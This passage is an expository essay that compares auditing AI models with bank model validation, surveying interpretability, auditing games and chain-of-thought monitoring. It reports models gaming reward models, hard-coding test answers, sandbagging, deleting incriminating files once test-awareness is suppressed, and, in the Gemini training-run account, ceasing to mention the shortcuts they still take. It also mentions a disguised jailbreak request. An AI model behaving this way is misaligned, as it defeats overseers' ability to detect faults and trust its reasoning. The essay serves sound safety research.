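The first term penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately, and the second for using many entries of f at once. The list f can have millions of entries, but only a few are above zero for any given word. Each entry is a feature. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the passages that make it most active. If they are all about Texas, she labels the feature "Texas". Often another language model writes the labels.

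A probe is simpler. The researcher starts with a concept, collects texts that do and don't involve it, and fits a formula that predicts from the activations which kind of text the model is processing. This is usually a logistic formula like the one behind the credit scorecard, with activations in place of facts about the applicant. Probes take little computation and are often accurate, but the researcher has to know in advance what she is looking for. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not be using it.

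Features and probes describe the state of a network at one point. A design reviewer also wants to know how one state leads to the next, which requires finding circuits, the connections through which features produce an output. To find circuits, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of a model's neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a tool similar to the autoencoder. This produced a replacement model built from parts that people can label.

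The replacement is only approximate, so for each prompt the researchers, who work at Anthropic, add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. With these corrections the replacement gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

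effect = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph maps these effects from the words of the prompt to the word the model produces. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. The researchers remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

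### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, but the model could have memorised a similar sentence.

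The researchers grouped related features and followed the connections between the groups. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths led to features that promoted the answer "Austin". A direct connection also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both the two-step route and something closer to memory.

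All this describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. The researchers therefore suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

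This is close to what a validator does with a scorecard. The researchers found an intermediate step in the calculation and used it to correctly predict how the model would respond to a change. SHAP could have shown that the word "Dallas" contributed to the answer, but not that it did so through a representation of Texas.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

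Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps in a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the replacement model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's only half the time, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest words. In one representative graph, the researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output to the words of the prompt. The other 39 per cent came from error terms, which have no known cause or label. A more lenient measure, which also counts partial explanations, came to 80 per cent.

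Error terms can be most common in the cases that would interest a validator. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with jumbled capitals and misspellings, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph could not show why, because almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms. The transcoder had learned its features from ordinary text, which this request did not resemble.

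Copying the original model's attention also leaves the graphs unable to explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, and it chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because B was marked internally as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, and a validator would send back an explanation of a credit decision with the same gap.

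### Searching for a hidden goal

The examples so far involve harmless questions with known answers. Researchers test whether interpretability can expose something that a model conceals by planting a fault in the model and having others look for it.

The best-known planted fault comes from an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which Lindsey and colleagues summarise. When training a language model, developers often use a reward model, a program that imitates human raters, to score its answers. Marks's team gave a language model fictional research about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit the other biases described in the research without being trained to, which suggests that it had acquired a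 general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced this aim inside the model. Outside conversations between a person and an assistant, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional research. When the researchers formatted text as such a conversation, the feature was active in all 100 of their tests, whatever the subject, compared with one in 100 when the same text lacked that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem, one of the supposed biases, from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model's habit of recommending chocolate depended much less on these features, because direct training had also created a separate mechanism for it.

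The researchers knew the goal before they traced it, whereas auditors would not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that searched without knowing the goal found it. In another auditing game, auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. These results suggest that people who search for a concealed fault can find it, but that observing behaviour is sometimes not enough. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, so it is hard to establish from such games how much each tool contributed.

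### Benchmarks for auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the game as often as necessary. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using one extra tool at a time and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

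With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. It dropped the chat format and had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40 to 47 per cent with the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it with the models that had the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group.

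Part of the problem was how the investigator used the tools. One model secretly cheated on programming exercises by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have done better. In one of the successes, an autoencoder's features on AI regulation helped the investigator find a model's hidden opposition to such regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With each of two tools that did not look inside the model, the investigator found it in 15.

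An interpretability tool can also seem useful only because nobody tested how much good questioning of the model would reveal without it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as acting only if logging is off and oversight is low. Each model saw ten facts per case, and its rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give no explanation, and a third learned to cite facts that played no part in the rule. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, which guessing would get right about half the time.

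| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Questioning the model directly works best when its answers are truthful. When it gives no answer or misleading ones, relevance patching improves the agent's accuracy by about four percentage points, while autoencoders and circuit tracing make no reliable difference.

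The most useful internal tools were forms of sensitivity analysis. A gradient measures how much the yes-or-no score would move if the representation of one fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. In one scenario, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It accounted for about 2 per cent or less with the tools that were not based on gradients or that passed gradients through an autoencoder. Those tools mostly detected which facts the model was given, not which of them it used.

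A planted rule in a small model is a favourable case because there is a definite answer to find. In ordinary models, odd behaviour arises without being planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of examples. In one, Google's model Gemma misread a short piece of code that picked a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names of the inputs caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 attempts.

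Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict which such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the text of the conversation. Others could also use sparse autoencoders or either of two newer tools, one that describes a model's activations in plain English and one that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for agents from three companies, and after a stronger model had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

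The tools probably did poorly here because a natural mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, whereas a planted secret appears in the activations as a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. This difference would also help explain why the same kinds of tools had done well in some earlier auditing games. The tools reported the input names and the mistake but hardly ever connected the two. The plain-English tool stated the cause for 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed a model's behaviour.

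### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read a model's internals but not alter them, because altering them would come too close to running the edit and seeing what happened. A validator is free to alter them. The clearest results so far, including those on Dallas and the hidden goal, came from experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal activity and watched what it did next.

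Anthropic used this approach to study whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company gave it 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 cases it also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what happened when researchers tried to remove that awareness.

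They first needed to locate it. Some of the candidates were autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of sentences. For example, the researchers recorded the activations after "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those after "The following is a real scenario". If v is the difference, they replaced the activations x at every word with

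x − c × v

where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense, so they adjusted it by trial and error.

All 14 changes the researchers tried made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 per cent of the situations. As a control, they suppressed ten random features at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

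The experiment provides an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, one of the numbers that transcripts alone could not provide. If Sonnet 4.5 suspected all of these tests and would suspect nothing in real use, the tests would understate its rate of misbehaviour in situations like these by up to about 9 percentage points. That gap matters, but it would not account for all of the improvement over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same situations without any interference. In a second set of tests, on sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a third, on financial crime, it stayed at zero.

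These are rough estimates. Most of the changes produced rates of 5 per cent or less, and by the rule of three, even no failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 per cent. Suppressing the directions may have removed something besides awareness of tests, such as ordinary caution. In one case the altered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that the change may simply have damaged its reasoning. The features also only weakly predicted which unaltered runs would go wrong. Still, a validator would learn more from this experiment than from another hundred tests without a failure.

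Evidence from 2026 points the same way but is thinner. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company says the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes using interpretability tools to look for awareness that the model does not put into words, and for hidden reasoning about whoever is grading it. Most of these findings come with warnings about how far to trust them.

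### Who checks the explanation?

Those warnings reflect the lack of any later event that confirms an explanation, which is also a problem for SHAP. The problem is worst for the questions where interpretability would be most valuable because no other method can answer them, such as whether Mythos 5 privately suspected it was being tested.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that researchers should test the tools on similar questions with known answers, and rely on them elsewhere according to how well they perform. A bank would treat any new instrument the same way. By that standard, their own negative result weakens the case for the harder uses, because if a tool can't identify which words misled a model about a line of code, there is little reason to trust its findings about the model's unstated suspicions.

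Defenders of interpretability sometimes answer that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English question because part of its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

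A better defence is that the tools are new and the trials narrow. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, and a method that followed the connections between features might recover the missing causes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw readings from inside a model are too long and noisy for an AI investigator to use without a lot of filtering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that current tools do not clearly help AI investigators, but expects that a capable enough investigator with many tools would be hard for a model to deceive. This has not yet been shown. The faults planted in these trials are, if anything, easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave visible traces.

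### A clean audit

Even if the tools improve and auditors can find most planted faults, a validator who approves a model has to make a different kind of claim, that the model has no serious fault she doesn't know about.

An example shows how far apart the two are. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit finds such a goal 58 per cent of the time, the average for the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

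(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

So the audit has reduced the risk from 10 to 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22 per cent, the risk would fall only to about 8 per cent. Both figures overstate how much an audit would help, since the investigator in AuditBench knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

The success rate also comes only from faults that researchers thought to plant. Hubinger therefore considered auditing games a test of the tools, not of how well anyone understands a particular model. In a comment on the original proposal, Hubinger added that a test of understanding should give guarantees about the worst case. Developers who show only that they understand a model on average, over a narrow set of inputs, are in the same position as someone who relies on its test results. Similarly, when error terms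 account for 39 per cent of the influence on an output, the source of that influence is unknown, and a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in the rest can't rule out a problem in that part.

Hubinger also suggested a more modest standard, under which developers would have to explain exactly why each past failure occurred, much as banks investigate failed back-tests. A company could actually meet or fail this standard, and meeting it might prevent some later disasters. But the standard applies only after something has failed, and Hubinger noted that some failures may be impossible to recover from.

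### What a reviewer can use now

With access to the weights, the reviewer of the memo-writing model could now test whether it infers the business owner's race from a name. She could look for features that represent race, suppress them, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, she has found a fault that reading the instructions or the accounts could not have revealed. If it doesn't, the model may still represent race in a form that the features she suppressed do not capture. She would probably need the vendor's help, because the vendor has the weights.

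Interpretability has therefore strengthened sensitivity analysis more than any other part of a design review, because reviewers can now test the effect of concepts inside the model as well as the words in its input. Labelled features partly substitute for a list of variables, and for some outputs reviewers also get a sketch of the main steps. The Russian replies suggest that the tools can sometimes help reviewers trace a model's behaviour to errors in the training data, though in that case a good guess would have worked as well.

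Interpretability does not yet give reviewers anything comparable to a scorecard's assumptions. An attribution graph covers one output for one prompt. It might show that a late payment made the model more cautious in one memo, but the reviewer wants to know how the model treats late payments in general, and whether that would change in a recession. Ameisen and colleagues have tried to read such general rules from the connections in the replacement model, and succeeded for the addition of small numbers. In other cases, they often found the connections harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts.

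Interpretability also addresses opacity but doesn't supply the expertise that validators lack. Unlike the memo alone, a graph could confirm that the company's long leases were the model's real reason for calling the debt risky, but it couldn't confirm that the reason was a good one.

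## Can checking a model's reasoning replace understanding the model?

A reviewer who cannot understand how a model works, and cannot wait for outcomes, can still read what the model wrote. If it wrote a credit memo, she can check the memo's argument step by step. This covers only one output, while a design review covers the whole model, but she can do it before the bank lends any money, which is too early for outcome monitoring. Checking the memo may also be easier than writing it, since people can often follow a proof they could not have found.

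### Scoring the steps or the answer

Suppose a bank limits a company's debt to a multiple of its annual earnings and counts leases as debt. A company has $60 million of loans, $20 million of lease obligations and earnings of $20 million, so its ratio is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. The memo-writing model omits the leases and uses the previous year's earnings of $15 million. It calculates 60 / 15, which is also 4. Anyone who checks only the ratio will mark it correct. If the leases had come to $60 million, the true ratio would have been 6, and the model would still have reported 4.

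AI developers face the same choice when they train a model. They can score only the final answer (outcome supervision), which takes little effort if a computer can compare it with an answer key, or they can score every step (process supervision), which requires someone to read the reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two, done at DeepMind with primary-school arithmetic problems. The researchers trained one version of their language model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They trained another on its own attempts, keeping only those that ended in the right number. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3 per cent of the time for the first and 23.5 per cent for the second.

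Raters then checked the working behind correct answers. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4 per cent of the solutions from the version trained to imitate people, and in 19.8 per cent of those from the version trained on answers alone. One solution from the answer-trained version correctly worked out that a man would use 12 face masks every two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed, even about school arithmetic. The 19.8 per cent figure falls to 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

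Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and much more marking. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the estimates to score a whole solution:

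score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and the reviewer can see which step lowered it. When this reward model chose among as many as 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. It also beat a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On recent exams that the language model could not have seen in training, the reward model trained on steps scored 72.9 per cent and the one trained on final answers scored 63.8 per cent.

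The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of marking differed. Marking steps still produced the better reward model. The researchers attribute the earlier tie on final answers to scale, because in their own experiments a little process supervision appeared to do about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

Small doubts about individual steps compound quickly under this formula. A correct solution with 100 steps, each scored at 0.98, gets a total score of only 0.13. Similarly, a human reviewer who judged each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would have about a one in eight chance of judging all 100 steps correctly.

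### Who can mark the steps?

The people who marked steps in these experiments had answers to check against, which a validator may not have. Uesato and colleagues gave their raters a full reference solution to each problem, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. A validator has neither if the model solves problems that nobody else can solve.

Process supervision needs more expertise than outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. Anyone can score a finished layout by measuring its area and power use, but scoring each design decision requires knowing how to lay out chips. They suggest that AI could help people judge steps, for instance through debate between models.

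A model can mark the steps instead. Human marking is expensive and hard to scale up, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so most recent work trains models to judge steps with less human help. The method has spread beyond mathematics to science and medicine. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology. Its model judges each step, classifies any error and gives a verdict on the whole protocol.

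These automatic markers also have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those they were trained on, and do worse than a general language model asked to criticise each step. This is a serious limitation because validators need the most help with the hardest cases. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to score well with such a marker can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. When the steps are actions, such as the moves of an AI agent, people may not agree on what makes a single step correct. Developers then estimate each step's value from the eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), so checking the process still depends on outcomes.

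A model trained only on outcomes can also learn to judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's marks for individual steps 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time, probably because recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses this effect deliberately by rewarding a model only for judging correctly whether a solution is right, which also makes the model better at checking steps.

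A marker trained on outcomes can learn to judge reasoning when bad steps lead to bad outcomes. In mathematics they usually do, but Uesato and colleagues caution that other subjects may differ. Lending does differ, because if 97 per cent of borrowers repay, a memo that recommends a loan for a bad reason will look right nearly every time, and a marker trained on repayments will learn very little about reasoning.

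### Can a model write its own documentation?

Language models now routinely write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer. This looks like the documentation expected under SR 11-7. Developers take weeks to write that documentation and it soon goes out of date, whereas a model produces a chain of thought automatically with every output.

A reviewer could check the model's written reasoning as an argument. If the facts are right and each step follows, the conclusion holds, however the model reached it. But a validator who approves a model is also approving its next 10,000 memos, and she can use the reasoning in this memo to predict those only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. This property is called faithfulness. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written reasoning may not have it, because most of the computation happens in the network's activations.

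Researchers cannot yet read most of that work directly, so they test faithfulness by experiment. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning. A bank could run the same test on its memos by adding a note that the chief executive likes the borrower, then checking whether the recommendation changes and whether the reasoning mentions the note.

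Other experiments alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one in which researchers cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning. The survey concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one kind of memo may not carry over to another. It also cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one type of hint.

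*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids artificial hints by looking for contradictions instead. For instance, a tester can ask whether company A is riskier than company B, and separately whether B is riskier than A. If the model answers yes both times and argues plausibly for each answer, at least one argument is wrong, and something other than the arguments is probably driving the answers. This test suits a validator who knows less than the model, because she can spot the contradiction without knowing which company is riskier. Models trained to reason did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

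### Reading the reasoning to catch bad behaviour

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still be useful. If a model writes that it plans to copy the expected answers into its code, a reader can stop it, even if the model leaves out other parts of its reasoning. Monitorability is how well a reader, whether a person or another model, can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that reasoning can appear faithful without being monitorable, because it can omit a key factor.

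In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a model's reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as universities, government and independent safety groups. They include Evan Hubinger, who had argued for testing how well developers understand their models.

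There is good reason to expect hard tasks to be easier to monitor. A person can add two small numbers in their head but needs paper to multiply two long ones. If a model also needs to write out a long calculation, it cannot easily leave that calculation out of its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. When a hint gave the answer directly, the models often followed it without saying so. When using the hint required a calculation, they followed it without saying so hardly more often than the baseline rate.

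Whether a task is hard enough to require written reasoning depends on the model. Next year's models may not need to write out a calculation that today's models do, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models' growing ability to solve problems without a chain of thought is already casting doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. Before relying on written reasoning, developers would therefore need to test what a model can do without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes such tests a condition for any robust safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) and concludes that developers could not yet build one based on this monitoring.

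*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict what the model will do. It may include that information in a form nobody can follow. Or it may be complete and clear, and the reader may still draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's automated monitor made this third kind of mistake when it concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that a real system was simulated. A credit reviewer who does not know lease accounting could make the same kind of mistake.

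The paper focuses mainly on missing information, because even an expert reader cannot make up for it. It proposes training models explicitly so that their reasoning makes their behaviour easier to predict. This training improved monitorability in several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already deteriorated, and was linked to gains in faithfulness. The researchers have not established how well the gains would hold up under further training or against a model that tries to evade its monitor.

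### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by still taking shortcuts but no longer mentioning them.

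The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

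Suppose those features track the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 of them at the start. The totals would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted admitted shortcuts would show a 10 per cent improvement in a model that was taking 26 per cent more shortcuts. A monitor that searched for telltale words would show a much larger improvement.

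This was a small run and not part of building any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer took the model's reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

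This result complicates the case for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding good steps is safer than rewarding good answers because it directly encourages reasoning that people approve of. But if developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing, much as human ratings became weaker evidence once developers trained models on them. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem because they used their step marks only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model does, whether or not the behaviour is good.

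Some models may also be able to change what they write in their reasoning when they have a reason to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best case for checking steps, because a computer can check all of them. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write both theorems and proofs. It accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a tiny example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

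1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A is true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.
5. So A implies that B implies A, by lines 1 and 4.

To check line 4, a computer only has to confirm that it has the right form, given lines 2 and 3. A could mean that the company has long leases and B that interest rates will rise, and the check would require no knowledge of leases or interest rates. It also doesn't matter how the author found the proof or what they were thinking, so the problem of faithfulness does not arise.

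On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each used this method to establish a result in theoretical computer science that had been open since 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products, each made by taking one number from every row and column. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. VP is the class of formulas that a small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent (Naru News, *What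 is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). The two companies' models proved that the classes differ.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's proof of the algebraic version of P≠NP runs to 70 pages and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines. Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had worked through it. Producing the proofs took more expertise than any potential reviewer had, since no person had managed to prove the result in 47 years, but the steps could still be checked.

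### What people still have to check

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem written in Lean. As 新智元 explains, someone still has to check that this theorem is the one people meant, and that the formal version has not changed a definition or got an assumption wrong.

The bank's debt limit shows how easily this can happen. Suppose someone writes the rule in Lean as "debt divided by earnings is at most 4" and asks for a proof that every approved company satisfies it. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's standard library sets the result to zero for convenience. A company with $80 million of debt and no earnings would therefore have a ratio of 0 and pass. A company that makes a loss would also pass, because its ratio is negative. The proof would be valid even though the rule allows loans to some of the riskiest borrowers.

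The VP ≠ VNP theorem has a similar trap. In some number systems used in algebra, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding a number is the same as subtracting it. The permanent then equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute would be false in those systems, so a reader has to check which number systems the theorem covers.

This kind of checking is manageable because the reader has to understand the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof, which is far longer. Experts have understood the question since 1979, and the reader doesn't need to know how to answer it. Having two proofs also helps. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at key points. If the two companies also wrote their formal statements separately, comparing the statements would be a form of benchmarking and would probably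 reveal a mistake in either one.

Most of what banks want to know has no such formal statement. Whether a company can carry $80 million of debt depends on next year's sales, interest rates, and what "carry" means. One could define "carry" as making every payment for five years, then prove that the company will do so if sales fall by no more than 10 per cent. The validator would no longer need to check the reasoning, but she would still have to judge, without help from Lean, whether sales might fall further than that. AI developers are in a similar position because nobody has written an accepted formal definition of a harmless answer or of a model that shares its developers' aims.

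*Lie to Me* also notes a limit of methods that translate a model's reasoning into formal symbols and have a program carry out the steps. These methods avoid the question of faithfulness for structured problems, but they do not extend to open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into formal symbols.

Parts of a decision can still have exact specifications. A program could check a memo's arithmetic, whether the loan complies with the bank's written limits, and whether each figure matches the accounts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies similar checks to AI systems that build their answers from small programmed operations. Each operation has declared input and output types, and a program tests whether each step conforms to them. Unlike a trained marker, such a check needs no examples of good and bad steps, and it can be exhaustive for the properties it covers. A test could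 have caught JPMorgan's spreadsheet error by comparing the spreadsheet's formula with the intended one, which used an average. But a step that is declared to return a percentage can pass a check of its output type even when the percentage is wrong.

### Correct results that nobody understands

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to decide how to treat correct results that their authors cannot explain. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the solutions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that such authors probably could not explain their result, why it matters or what to study next.

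The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The public list shows 1,665. Each author may now appear on at most five papers, and STOC requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI, including to check proofs.

Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but the instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

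Under SR 11-7, banks could similarly hire outside specialists but were expected to have someone inside the bank who understood their findings. A bank needs that person partly to find out whether the specialists are right, whereas STOC has other ways to establish that a proof is right. Its authors are expected to understand their work because researchers attend a conference to learn from each other.

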